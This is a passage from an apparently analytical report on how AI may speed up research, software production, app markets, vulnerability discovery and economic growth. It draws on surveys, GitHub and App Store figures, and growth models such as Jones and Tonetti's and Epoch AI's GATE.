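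The conference can therefore reject a correct and important proof because its author cannot explain it. That makes sense for a meeting meant partly to help researchers learn from one another, and it pushes authors to develop some of the understanding that Aaronson thinks leads to applications. It is less useful for identifying which of 1,665 papers matter. The cap on submissions reduces the volume, but AI reviewers may end up doing much of the sorting, and allowing them is probably the conference's most consequential change.

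### Quick tests do not guarantee faster progress

Software security had a similar surge some months before mathematics did. cURL, a tool that many programs use to transfer data, disclosed nine security flaws in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, went from six to 39 by early August. The harm grew much less than the number of flaws. Across all software, newly recorded flaws rose 45 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose 10 percent. Many of the new flaws were minor, and attacks can come months or years after a flaw is published.

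The August survey that collected these figures found no clear acceleration in programmers' attempts to beat efficiency records, another group of problems with quick tests. Stockfish, a leading chess program, kept gaining about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware, and its developers credited a language model with only one small change. The survey's explanations include lower spending on these problems and discoveries that AI companies keep to themselves. Progress has since sped up on one of the problems, multiplying large matrices. In October OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowered the exponent in the number of steps from about 2.37 to 9/4. Six earlier improvements since 2010 had lowered it by only 0.0024 in total.

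So research can move this fast only if tests cost little. Somebody must also provide the computing power, and the problem must have room for improvement. Software products can also go from idea to test on one machine, and "What happens when software becomes cheap to make" covers the consequences.

### A drug candidate's journey

Medicine is different because testing takes most of the time. Developing a drug starts with a protein involved in a disease, and AI already helps at this stage. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which MacAskill and Moorhouse compare to millions of researcher-years of laboratory work. Chemists then design molecules that act on the protein, make the most promising ones and test them in cells and animals.

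Trials in people normally have three phases. In the first, researchers give the drug to a few dozen volunteers, mainly to find a safe dose. In the second, they look for signs of benefit in perhaps a few hundred patients. In the third, they compare the drug with a placebo or the existing treatment in a larger group, often thousands. A regulator then reviews the results. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval.

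A drug that needed four years of design, one of animal tests, six of trials and one of review would take twelve years to develop. An AI that did the design instantly would cut this to eight years, making development 1.5 times as fast. More thinking cannot shorten the trials in the same way, because doctors who want to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks over three years have to follow patients for three years. A hard takeoff could be over before a drug designed on its first day reached the second phase of trials.

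AI could do more by changing which drugs enter the trials. If one in five succeeded instead of one in ten, the same hospitals and volunteers would produce twice as many medicines, though each would take as long as before. Stronger drugs also need smaller trials. The number of patients required falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Blood tests that reliably predict later illness would save years, but researchers would first have to follow patients for years to show that the tests are reliable.

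Covid-19 showed how much urgency can shorten the steps after a vaccine is designed. Moderna settled on its design within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. The company overlapped the trial phases and began manufacturing before it had the results. So many people were catching the virus that the final trial produced a result within months. The whole process was several times faster than usual, and none of the gain came from faster design. Trials for a slow disease such as Alzheimer's cannot produce results so quickly.

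### Materials and automated laboratories

Work on new materials falls somewhere between proofs and drugs. A computer can propose a crystal and calculate whether it should be stable, but somebody still has to make it. An automated laboratory, in which a computer directs robots to mix, heat and measure samples, removes the pauses between experiments.

How much automation speeds up research depends on whether each experiment relies on earlier results. If a reaction takes ten hours in a furnace, a chemist might run one a day, while a robot working around the clock can run 2.4 a day in one furnace, or 120 a day in fifty. With fifty furnaces, the robot gets through a list of independent samples 120 times faster than the chemist. But if each experiment depends on the last result, a sequence of a hundred takes the robot about six weeks, however many furnaces it has, compared with a hundred days for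 the chemist.

Better judgement can shorten the sequence of experiments, and good simulations can replace some of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect simulation to replace many physical experiments in materials science, biochemistry and robotics. This works only as far as people can trust the simulation. If a material behaves in ways that nobody has measured, researchers have to measure that behaviour before they can simulate it reliably.

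### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse still think AI will more likely than not produce a century's worth of technological progress within ten years. To convey the pace, they imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the decade after 1925. In that timeline, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926 and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and people land on the Moon in mid-1929.

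They calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would take at least a 600-fold rise in research effort over that decade. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Human research effort grows about 4 percent a year, but progress stays roughly steady because ideas get harder to find. At that rate, effort would grow about fiftyfold over a century. Making the same progress ten times faster takes ten times the effort at each point, so by the end of the decade effort would need to be about 500 times its starting level. In their conservative case, effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

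Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted a similar acceleration in biology and medicine, which he called the "compressed 21st century". He expected 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. That is also a tenfold acceleration, but in the fields where tests take longest. Binder's comparison shows that mathematics has already gone about five times faster than that, yet medicine has not sped up with it.

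Extra thinking may soon add little to innovation because experiments and construction set the pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly accept this objection and, to be cautious, raise the required growth in research effort from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. This helps only if more thinking can make up for missing experiments. If the two are complements, as in the models with an elasticity below 1 in "Limits on the speed-up: computing power, experiments and training time", more thinking cannot push progress past a fixed limit.

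Other arguments for rapid progress are stronger. With so much AI labor available, laboratories could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on planning experiments and extracting more information from the data. They would also have a strong incentive to build more equipment and, later, robots to run it. Overall progress is an average across fields, so enough advances in mathematics, computing and simulation could amount to a century of progress even if medicine did not advance.

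The last reply depends on what people want the progress for. If half of the work runs 50 times faster and half runs 1.5 times faster, like the drug above, the simple average is a speed-up of almost 26. But for an invention that needs equal amounts of both kinds of work, one after the other, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of only 2.9. Most of the things people hope for from faster research, such as cures and cheap energy, need both kinds of work in this way, so a century of progress could exist on paper long before it reached hospitals.

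Building a technology can be slow even after the research is done, and some of the improvement comes from building it. Solar panels have become more than 200 times cheaper per watt since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, so the price has fallen by about a quarter with each doubling of capacity. Laboratory research brought part of that fall, but manufacturers also learned by making panels, and they could not have learned much faster without building factories faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to take over this work eventually and build more robots, but they expect a gradual start because people will have to help build the first ones.

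A tenfold speed-up across all technology within the first few years therefore looks unlikely, although it is plausible over a longer period if robots and automated laboratories multiply. In a takeoff lasting months, proofs, algorithms and designs would come first, followed by products that existing factories can make. New medicines and new kinds of factory would come years later.

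## What happens when software becomes cheap to make

Faster research should lead to innovation sooner in software than in almost any other field, because one person at a desk can think of an app, build it, test it and offer it for sale. Building software has become much cheaper since early 2025, when coding agents, which write, run and correct code themselves, came into wide use. So far, developers have produced far more code and many more apps, but people use apps little more than before.

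### More code and more apps

Programmers store and share code on GitHub, where each saved set of changes is called a commit. GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, said in early April that the site had one billion commits in 2025 and was now getting 275 million a week, on course for 14 billion in 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The real growth is probably less than fourteenfold. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* puts the total at 7.4 billion commits a month, six times as many as a year earlier. That implies about 1.2 billion in one month of the previous year, more than Daigle's figure for all of 2025, so the two counts must cover different things. Sixfold is the safer estimate of growth. To handle the increase, GitHub needed another 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage.

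Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40 percent of GitHub pull requests in September, up from 17 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). A pull request asks a project's maintainers to accept a set of changes. Maintainers accepted about 108 million a month in the year to September, up from 43 million a month in GitHub's previous annual report, *Octoverse* (2025). Accepted pull requests grew about 2.5-fold, much less than commits, although part of the difference comes from comparing yearly averages for pull requests with single months for commits.

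Product launches have also multiplied. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that people presented an average of 3,846 projects a month over the past year on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, compared with 823 in early 2022. Sensor Tower, a firm that analyses the app market, estimates that Apple's App Store gained about 600,000 new apps in 2025, 30 percent more than in 2024, and another 560,000 in the first half of 2026 (The Star, *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?*, 2026). Citing the same firm, TechSpot (2026) expects more than a million new apps this year at that pace, compared with the record of 890,000 set in 2016. Appfigures, a rival firm, found a similar surge, with launches across Apple's and Google's stores up 104 percent in April (Digital Today, 2026).

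Downloads and spending did not keep up. The worldwide figures below are also from Sensor Tower, as reported in the Chinese-language news report *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (吳, 2026).

| Measure | Period in 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| New apps in Apple's App Store | January to June | About +100% |
| Downloads from Apple's App Store | January to June | +2% |
| App downloads worldwide | July to September | +0.1% |
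| Purchases inside apps worldwide | July to September | +4.4% |
| Purchases inside generative AI apps | July to September | +103% |

In the third quarter, ChatGPT overtook TikTok as the app with the highest revenue. People are spending far more on AI assistants but little more on apps as a whole.

Adjust (2026), a company that sells measurement tools to app makers, reports more favourable figures. It found that installations rose 13 percent and sessions 5 percent in the first half of the year. These figures probably come mostly from its own customers, who are likely to be more established than the average newcomer. Even a 13 percent rise is far smaller than the rise in launches.

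### Between writing code and releasing a product

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code becomes finished software. Using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, they compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The figures below are for developers who had adopted every kind of tool, from autocomplete that suggests code as a person types to agents that work alone.

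| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers might adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, which would make the tool seem more effective than it is. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues made the same comparison for two products without AI. Developers also made many more commits when they adopted these products, but the increase soon fell to zero for one and 23 percent for the other, far below the lasting gain with AI.

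Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with new human effort. The elasticity of substitution between the two is about 0.25, so extra code is a very poor replacement for the people who review it and prepare it for release. In their data, autocomplete roughly tripled the amount of code. Their fitted model implies that this would raise releases by about 9 percent, and that even unlimited code would raise them by only 9.5 percent. Agents that work alongside the developer raised releases by about 20 percent, because they also help with later stages. The researchers think the gap between code and releases may narrow as AI takes over more of these stages.

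Faster delivery may also mean less reliable software. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by DORA, a research programme on software delivery, in which organisations that used more AI released changes faster but had less stable systems. The study does not establish that AI caused the instability.

### More ideas than Anthropic can pursue

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. Anthropic describes its surplus of ideas, initiatives, tools and simulations as an "explosion". Some of the extra work is clearly valuable. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated the job would have taken a person four years.

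Human review of code has become a bottleneck. Suppose a team can review 100 changes a week and agents start producing 150. After ten weeks, 500 changes are waiting, and a new one waits five weeks for review. The team can check each change less carefully, throw some away or find another reviewer. Anthropic added an automated reviewer, also based on Claude, and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website.

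People can also lose track of what they have started. One Anthropic employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." An automated reviewer does little to solve this problem, and it does not decide which of the surplus ideas deserve a team's attention. Anthropic suggests that finding and fixing such bottlenecks may become the most important skill an organisation can have.

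Engineers elsewhere also use agents for work they would otherwise have put off. In the survey behind *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), only one of 44 respondents said the work would have happened anyway, just more slowly. This helps explain why output grows faster than value. People usually do their most valuable tasks first, so the ones they put off tend to be worth less, even if a few prove important. Agents also use up some of the time they save. Of 67 respondents who described what wasted their time, 49 percent mentioned wrong or low-quality output, including plausible-looking mistakes.

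Managers can struggle to tell how much the extra work is worth. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes one organisation where AI-written code grew from about four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month, a 45-fold increase. An employee there was sure the tools were doing something but could not put a value on it in pounds.

### Why so few new apps find users

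Demirer and colleagues also followed new apps after launch. The total use of each month's new apps in their first three months stayed roughly flat on iPhones and Android phones, and kept falling for Chrome extensions. On iPhones, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent during 2025. They conclude that most of the additional apps do not reach users in meaningful numbers.

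The number of apps with an audience may still have grown. *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026) reports 235,800 new App Store apps in the first quarter of 2026, up 84 percent, which implies about 128,000 a year earlier. If 21 percent of the earlier group and 14 percent of the later one reached ten ratings, the number that did rose from about 27,000 to 33,000, or roughly one more for every 18 additional launches. There can therefore be more good apps even as each becomes harder to find. A user who picked new apps at random would need to try about seven to find one that reached ten ratings, up from five.

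Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the new apps are worse or users have no attention to spare. In 2025, the average user spent 3.6 hours a day in apps, only 1.1 percent more than the year before, and opened about ten different apps daily, according to gamedevreports' *Sensor Tower*. Total hours and downloads imply about four billion users, who downloaded an average of about 37 apps a year. More than 1.4 million new apps launched in 2025, but only about 10 percent gained meaningful traction, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *1.4 million apps launched in 2025, but only 10% broke through* (2026).

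Many of the newcomers also do the same job as an existing product. Malo and colleagues searched for open-source alternatives to 12 well-known commercial products, such as Photoshop and Notion, and found as many as 575, a third of them started since February 2025. Somebody who already has a good tool for merging PDF files gains very little from another one. Outright copies are worse, because users must also work out which version is genuine.

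Apps also need upkeep, because phones and connected services change and somebody has to repair whatever stops working. In a small sample, Malo and colleagues found that newer alternatives had a median of four contributors, compared with 167 for those that existed before ChatGPT. The older projects have had years longer to recruit, but a project with four contributors is more likely to be abandoned when two lose interest.

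App stores do some of the sorting. Apple's staff review every app by hand, and one developer complained in March of waiting about a month. Apple says it reviews 90 percent of submissions within 48 hours.

When software is cheap to make, people can try again after a weak start. Marco Pérez, a Chicago software engineer who had never made a mobile app, spent five weeks building a news reader with AI tools, and it earned about $500. His next app, which turns photos into digital postage stamps, took about a week and earned about $3,000. If nobody can predict which app will succeed, more attempts should eventually produce more successes, provided users are willing to try the new apps.

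### AI music on Deezer

Listeners have a similar surplus of music. The streaming service Deezer reported in October 2026 that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. But these tracks draw 1 to 3 percent of streams, and in 2025 up to 85 percent of their streams were fraudulent. If that were still true and the tracks drew 2 percent of streams, real listening to them could make up as little as 0.3 percent of all streams.

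Deezer labels these tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, so its policy partly explains the low figure. New tracks also compete with decades of familiar recordings, which would hold down their share even if people had made all of them. The comparison with apps is therefore loose, but it suggests how much a distributor can influence whether products that are cheap to make reach an audience.

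### More security flaws than people can fix

People can ignore a surplus of songs or apps, but ignoring reports of security flaws is dangerous. By mid-November 2026, the number of software vulnerabilities recorded that year had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, which has made flaws much cheaper to find in both old and new programs.

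Fixing a flaw takes longer than finding one. Somebody who knows the program has to confirm the flaw, change the code and check that nothing else breaks, and then every organisation that uses the program has to install the new version. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find flaws in important software, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious ones. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now patching flaws rather than discovering them. When VulnCheck later examined Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, it counted 217 marked as fixed, about 4 percent of the total, and 4,866 more that had been reported to the people responsible for the software. Some of those reports may have been too recent for a fix to be recorded.

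Attackers still exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws. But if that share holds now that the total has doubled, they would exploit twice as many flaws, a larger increase than the 10 percent rise in known exploited flaws in the first half of the year. Defenders can prioritise the flaws attackers are most likely to use, but they have to identify them before the attacks begin.

### Personal tools or trusted brands?

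Counts of apps and downloads could become meaningless if people mostly make software for themselves. A teacher might ask an agent for a seating planner that works for one awkward classroom, use it for a term and delete it. The planner would never appear in a store or get a rating, but it might be worth more to the teacher than a polished app made for thousands of schools.

Much of the software that organisations build is already small and for internal use. Malo and colleagues cite a survey by Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, in which 77 percent of developers who build software in-house said they make small scripts, and 63 percent said they make internal tools for their team. In a McKinsey survey of organisations in 97 countries, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one piece of software or added feature because it could make its own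 with coding agents. Neither survey shows how much money organisations saved by making their own software or whether it was any good.

Building software makes sense when its full cost is lower than that of buying it. Suppose ten people each pay $15 a month for a simple tool, which comes to $5,400 over three years. An agent could write a replacement for $200, and checking it might take $1,000 of staff time. Two hours of upkeep a month at $60 an hour would add $4,320, bringing the total to $5,520, slightly more than the subscription. Making the code free would save only $200, but cutting upkeep to half an hour a month would lower the total to $2,280. Personal software therefore depends more on agents that can keep a tool working than on agents that can write it more cheaply. One-off tools that need no upkeep are already much cheaper to build than to buy.

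Current spending supports the case for established brands. Ready-made software rose from 46.3 percent of American software investment in 2022 to 49.6 percent in 2025, while the share that firms built for themselves fell from 14.0 to 13.3 percent. However, these figures end before most of this year's surge. They also value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so they miss extra tools made by the same staff. In the Stack Overflow survey, only 18.6 percent of those who build in-house said they were replacing products from paid vendors.

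A brand also gives buyers someone to call when they lose data. The Craft suite, an open-source project to imitate Photoshop, Word and ten other major programs, reached 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days this autumn. In the project's own plans, the programs' median readiness for real work is 50 percent. For a business that depends on its documents, the missing half may include most of what it pays for. As the number of programs grows, buyers who cannot judge quality have more reason to stay with a familiar brand or follow a store's recommendations.

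Both outcomes seem likely, for different kinds of software. People can safely replace a file converter or a simple planner with their own versions, especially if they can check the results. They have more reason to keep a trusted supplier for payments, medical records or documents that hundreds of colleagues edit together. The makers of small paid utilities look most at risk, because they lack strong brands and customers could build most of what they sell. The companies that sell AI assistants could profit from personal software and also become powerful distributors, since an assistant can recommend an existing product or build a substitute.

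### If AI also proposed the products

In most of these examples, people still decided what to build. If AI systems also proposed products, they would add to a supply of ideas that is already larger than people can test, as Weitzman's theory of recombined ideas predicts. If every download in 2025 had gone to a new app, new apps would have averaged about 106,000 downloads each. With a hundred times as many launches and the same number of downloads, the average would be at most about 1,060.

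The proposals might also be alike. Agents in Anthropic's weak-supervision project converged on similar methods, and copies of one model might converge on similar products in the same way. Models are still poor at judging untried plans, so a company could let its AI launch thousands of products and keep the few that succeed. But each test would use up some of its customers' patience. Testing on simulated customers would avoid this, if their choices matched those of real people.

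An AI that proposes tools for one person could avoid much of this. If an assistant noticed somebody copying figures between two spreadsheets every Friday, it could offer a small program to do it, and would learn within a week whether the person kept using it. Such a tool needs no launch or advertising, and the user does not have to search for it. But the assistant would need access to a lot of private activity, and would have to avoid interrupting people with unwanted offers.

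AI could also ease the attention limit by helping buyers compare products. A person might try two or three accounting programs before choosing, whereas an agent could test two hundred with the person's own records. Unknown products would then have a better chance against famous ones, as long as the agent worked for the buyer and not for a vendor that paid for its recommendation. Sellers would also start designing products to score well in the agents' tests, much as website owners design pages to rank high in search results.

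In a hard takeoff, such agents could propose, build and compare software far faster than people do now. Tools that only other AI systems use could spread just as quickly, because no one has to pay attention to them. Products for people would spread more slowly, since each user still has to learn them, trust them and find time for them in a day that already includes 3.6 hours of app use.

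## Effects on growth, firms and jobs

Software could become a thousand times better in a year without making the whole economy grow much faster. People would still need food, homes, transport and medical care, and software can replace only a little of their spending on these. Economists use the term "weak links" for the parts of production that hold back the rest.

### Why a perfect sector adds so little

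Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what would happen if machines could suddenly do all of one sector's work in unlimited amounts. Let *s* be the sector's share of the economy, and let *σ* be the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks instead of between labour and computing power. If nothing else changes, total output grows by a factor of

(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

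At an elasticity of 0.5, the outer exponent is 1, so the factor is 1/(1 − *s*). If a sector that makes up 5 percent of the economy becomes infinitely productive, total output then rises by 5.3 percent. Making the sector ten times more productive would already raise output by 4.7 percent, so all further improvement adds only about half a percentage point. This is the ceiling from Amdahl's law, with shares of spending in place of shares of time.

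| Share of the economy that becomes infinitely productive | Output multiplies by, at elasticity 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 5% | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.17 |
| 33% (all cognitive work) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. In their model, it has to be lower than the elasticity between machines and workers, which studies mostly find to be between 0.3 and 0.7. Computers provide further evidence that the elasticity between tasks is low. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent. If businesses could easily substitute computing for other inputs, they would have bought so much more of it that its share would have risen.

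The formula assumes that the workers and machines a perfect sector no longer needs stay idle. If they moved into other work and were as productive as those already there, a perfect 5 percent sector would raise output by about 11 percent. This gain would still happen only once, so an economy that normally grows 2 percent a year might grow 13 percent in one year and then return to 2 percent.

Weak links may limit the benefits of AI more than they limit its dangers. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that breaking one link can do great damage to a chain. An AI that is superhuman only at software would add little to output, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system.

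### What explosive growth would require

For growth to stay high, AI has to keep taking over more tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automating a share *x* of the remaining human tasks in a year multiplies income per person by about (1/(1 − *x*))^(1/(1 − *σ*)), as long as the economy builds enough machines to do them. People also get about 0.5 percent better at their own tasks each year. Together these give the following growth rates:

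| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Growth at elasticity 0.3 | Growth at elasticity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (the historical pace) | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 4% (if all machines improved like computers) | 6.5% | 11% |
| 7% (30% of tasks within five years) | 11% | 20% |
| 17% (ten times the historical pace) | 31% | 60% |

Economists often call growth above 30 percent a year explosive. For output to double in one year, as in Christiano's definition of a fast takeoff, AI would have to take over about 38 percent of the tasks people still do that year, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3.

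Jones and Tonetti also model a case in which automation speeds up research, which then speeds up automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the old trend. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people, in which case growth eventually falls back to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve.

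The weakest part of this work is its estimates of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far companies had automated each one in different years, which they call a "heroic measurement". With the standard estimates, machines across American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Halving the automation rate reduces that minimum to 0.1 points. The general argument about weak links still holds, but the dates in the simulations deserve little confidence.

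Growth is much faster in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model in which investment buys computing power. The economy uses some of that power to train AI that can do more kinds of work and some to run "digital workers", whose output pays for more computing power. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth can pass 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year once it can do 50 to 70 percent. When they added cautious investors, developers who capture only part of the value of their research, and displaced workers who never find new tasks, growth still reached 12 percent a year with 40 percent of tasks automated.

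GATE also includes weak links, with an elasticity of about 0.6. At that value, the table above gives 20 percent growth if AI takes over 30 percent of tasks within five years, which is close to GATE's own figure. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast AI takes over tasks and whether it eventually takes over all of them. GATE assumes that enough computing power will automate any task, and that AI without a body can fully replace a plumber or a nurse.

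The model also assumes a single planner who invests for everyone's benefit. This planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain why real investors spend so much less, and they consider GATE's default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Some omissions make the model too cautious. For example, it leaves out technical progress outside AI, so an AI that discovered a better battery would add nothing to growth in the model.

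Other models also depend on the pace of automation, including the one in which Davidson and colleagues found infinite growth within six years. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because its author thinks automation will come sooner. Trammell and Korinek's survey of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), finds that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

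Most forecasters expect far milder effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was that the American economy would grow 2.5 percent a year, compared with about 1.7 percent in official long-run forecasts. Economists gave a 14 percent chance that AI would surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, the experts expected growth of only about 4 percent. Their forecasts differed mostly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of differing views on how capable it would become.

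Growth figures could also understate a takeoff. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) warns that real GDP growth could fall during full automation. GDP weights each product by its price, so a product that becomes almost free adds almost nothing to GDP, however much people use it. Epoch AI therefore suggests estimating how long particular technologies would take to build with a given AI workforce.

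### Does AI have to spread slowly?

The economic models mostly treat a task as automated once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, thinks automation takes decades after that point. He and Sayash Kapoor, his co-author on *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into four stages. Developers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people start to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Faster AI research directly speeds up only the first stage.

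Narayanan's main example is the electrification of factories. Steam-powered factories had one huge engine, which drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains came when they gave machines their own power supply and laid out the factory in the order of the work. That took 40 years, partly because companies also had to train and manage workers differently.

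Unreliability adds to the delay. If an AI agent completes 70 percent of tasks and always succeeds at the same ones, a company can give it only those, but if it fails unpredictably at any task three times in ten, someone has to check all its work. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the AI Futures Project, quotes Kapoor and Narayanan's example of how serious failures can be in medicine, a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

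AI researchers expect a long delay between machines that outperform people at every task and the full automation of labour. In a 2023 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, their median forecasts were 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second. Answers to such questions vary by a decade or more with the wording, but a gap of 69 years is hard to explain by wording alone. The survey predates most of the progress described here.

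There are good replies to the diffusion argument. Unlike electric motors, AI can help to reorganise the companies that adopt it by planning new workflows, connecting them to old systems and training staff. New companies can also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones that are slow to change. A developer that uses AI for its own research does not need anyone else to adopt it, so slow diffusion would not prevent a takeoff inside a laboratory.

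Adoption in 2026 supports both sides. The share of GitHub pull requests that agents draft more than doubled between March and September, a change over months rather than decades. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) cites a similar surge of code at Anthropic. But Narayanan would count both as early adoption. Finished releases have grown far less than code, as one would expect if companies had not yet reorganised the rest of the work.

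Narayanan accepts that a company might achieve recursive self-improvement in its laboratory, perhaps soon, but denies that this would quickly put everyone out of work. His case is strongest where regulators, patients or physical equipment limit the pace of change. It is weaker for work that AI could do from start to finish, because a customer can switch to a new supplier in a day without reorganising anything. He also hopes policy will prevent AI from running whole companies, so slow diffusion is partly a political choice.

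### How competition between firms would change

Faster research shortens a new product's lead over its rivals. Suppose a product costs $6 million to develop and earns $500,000 a month until competitors copy it. With a two-year lead, it earns $12 million. If AI lets competitors copy it in six months, it earns $3 million and the company loses half its investment.

The company can still profit if AI also cuts its development costs below $3 million. That is plausible for software, which AI makes cheaper to invent and to copy. A drug company would fare worse, because rivals could use AI to find a similar molecule while the original trials cost as much as ever. It would depend more on patents, and so might any company whose products are expensive to test.

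Clark says that one person can now write software that used to take an entire team. This is true of some products, but Narayanan's breakdown of software work suggests a limit. Engineers decide what to build, write and debug it, and then deliver it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for failures. He estimates that writing and debugging make up perhaps a third of the work. If AI did all of that third, a team of 90 would still need 60 people. To reduce the team to nine, AI would also have to do most of the deciding and delivering.

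If a team shrank from 90 people to nine, the number of pairs who may need to coordinate would fall from 4,005 to 36. Small companies could then enter markets that once required hundreds of employees, and large companies would have to rely on advantages other than their size.

In an economy with weak links, whoever owns the scarcest input can charge the most for it. That input is now often computing power, since every AI laboratory wants more chips than it can get. But computers' share of income has been falling, which suggests that chip owners may not keep this advantage. If supply catches up with demand, computing could become cheap while remaining essential, and most of the profit would go elsewhere.

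Private data should keep its value longer where AI cannot generate a substitute. A lift manufacturer with 30 years of repair records knows which parts fail, and a newcomer cannot work that out by reasoning alone. Trusted brands and distributors should gain in other industries as they do in software, and distributors can also charge the makers of competing products for access to customers. Narayanan notes that many companies already regard their private tests of AI systems as valuable intellectual property.

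A developer with a large lead might also keep its best model for itself and use it to enter other industries. *GATE* cannot represent this because its planner has no competitors and no reason to withhold anything. In a soft takeoff, rivals would probably catch up before the company expanded much. If a takeoff lasted only months, the leader could gain a large advantage in software and finance before rivals caught up, though it would still need years to build factories.

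Workers' share of income depends on whether any tasks still need people. In Jones and Tonetti's model, capital's share rises from about 40 percent to 100 percent if machines can eventually do everything. If a few essential tasks always need people, capital's share falls to zero, because machines become so plentiful that almost all income goes to the people doing those tasks. Even then, a worker whose task disappears could lose a great deal, for example if the remaining work takes years to learn.

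### Jobs, pay and productivity in 2026

The American job market weakened in late 2026, but the figures do not show AI replacing workers en masse. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent, because about 178,000 people left the labour force. People who stop looking for work are not counted as unemployed, so the rate can fall even when nobody finds a job.

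AI is only one possible cause of the weak hiring. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) cites high interest rates and inflation. One economist quoted by Rainey thought employers were running out of people to hire, since the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year. Job figures also vary too much from month to month for a single month to show much. Employers cut 156,000 jobs in February and added 214,000 in March, according to Brown (2026), *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*.

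Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Goldman also estimates that construction tied to data centres has added 319,000 jobs above trend, so building AI may so far have created more American jobs than companies say they have cut because of it.

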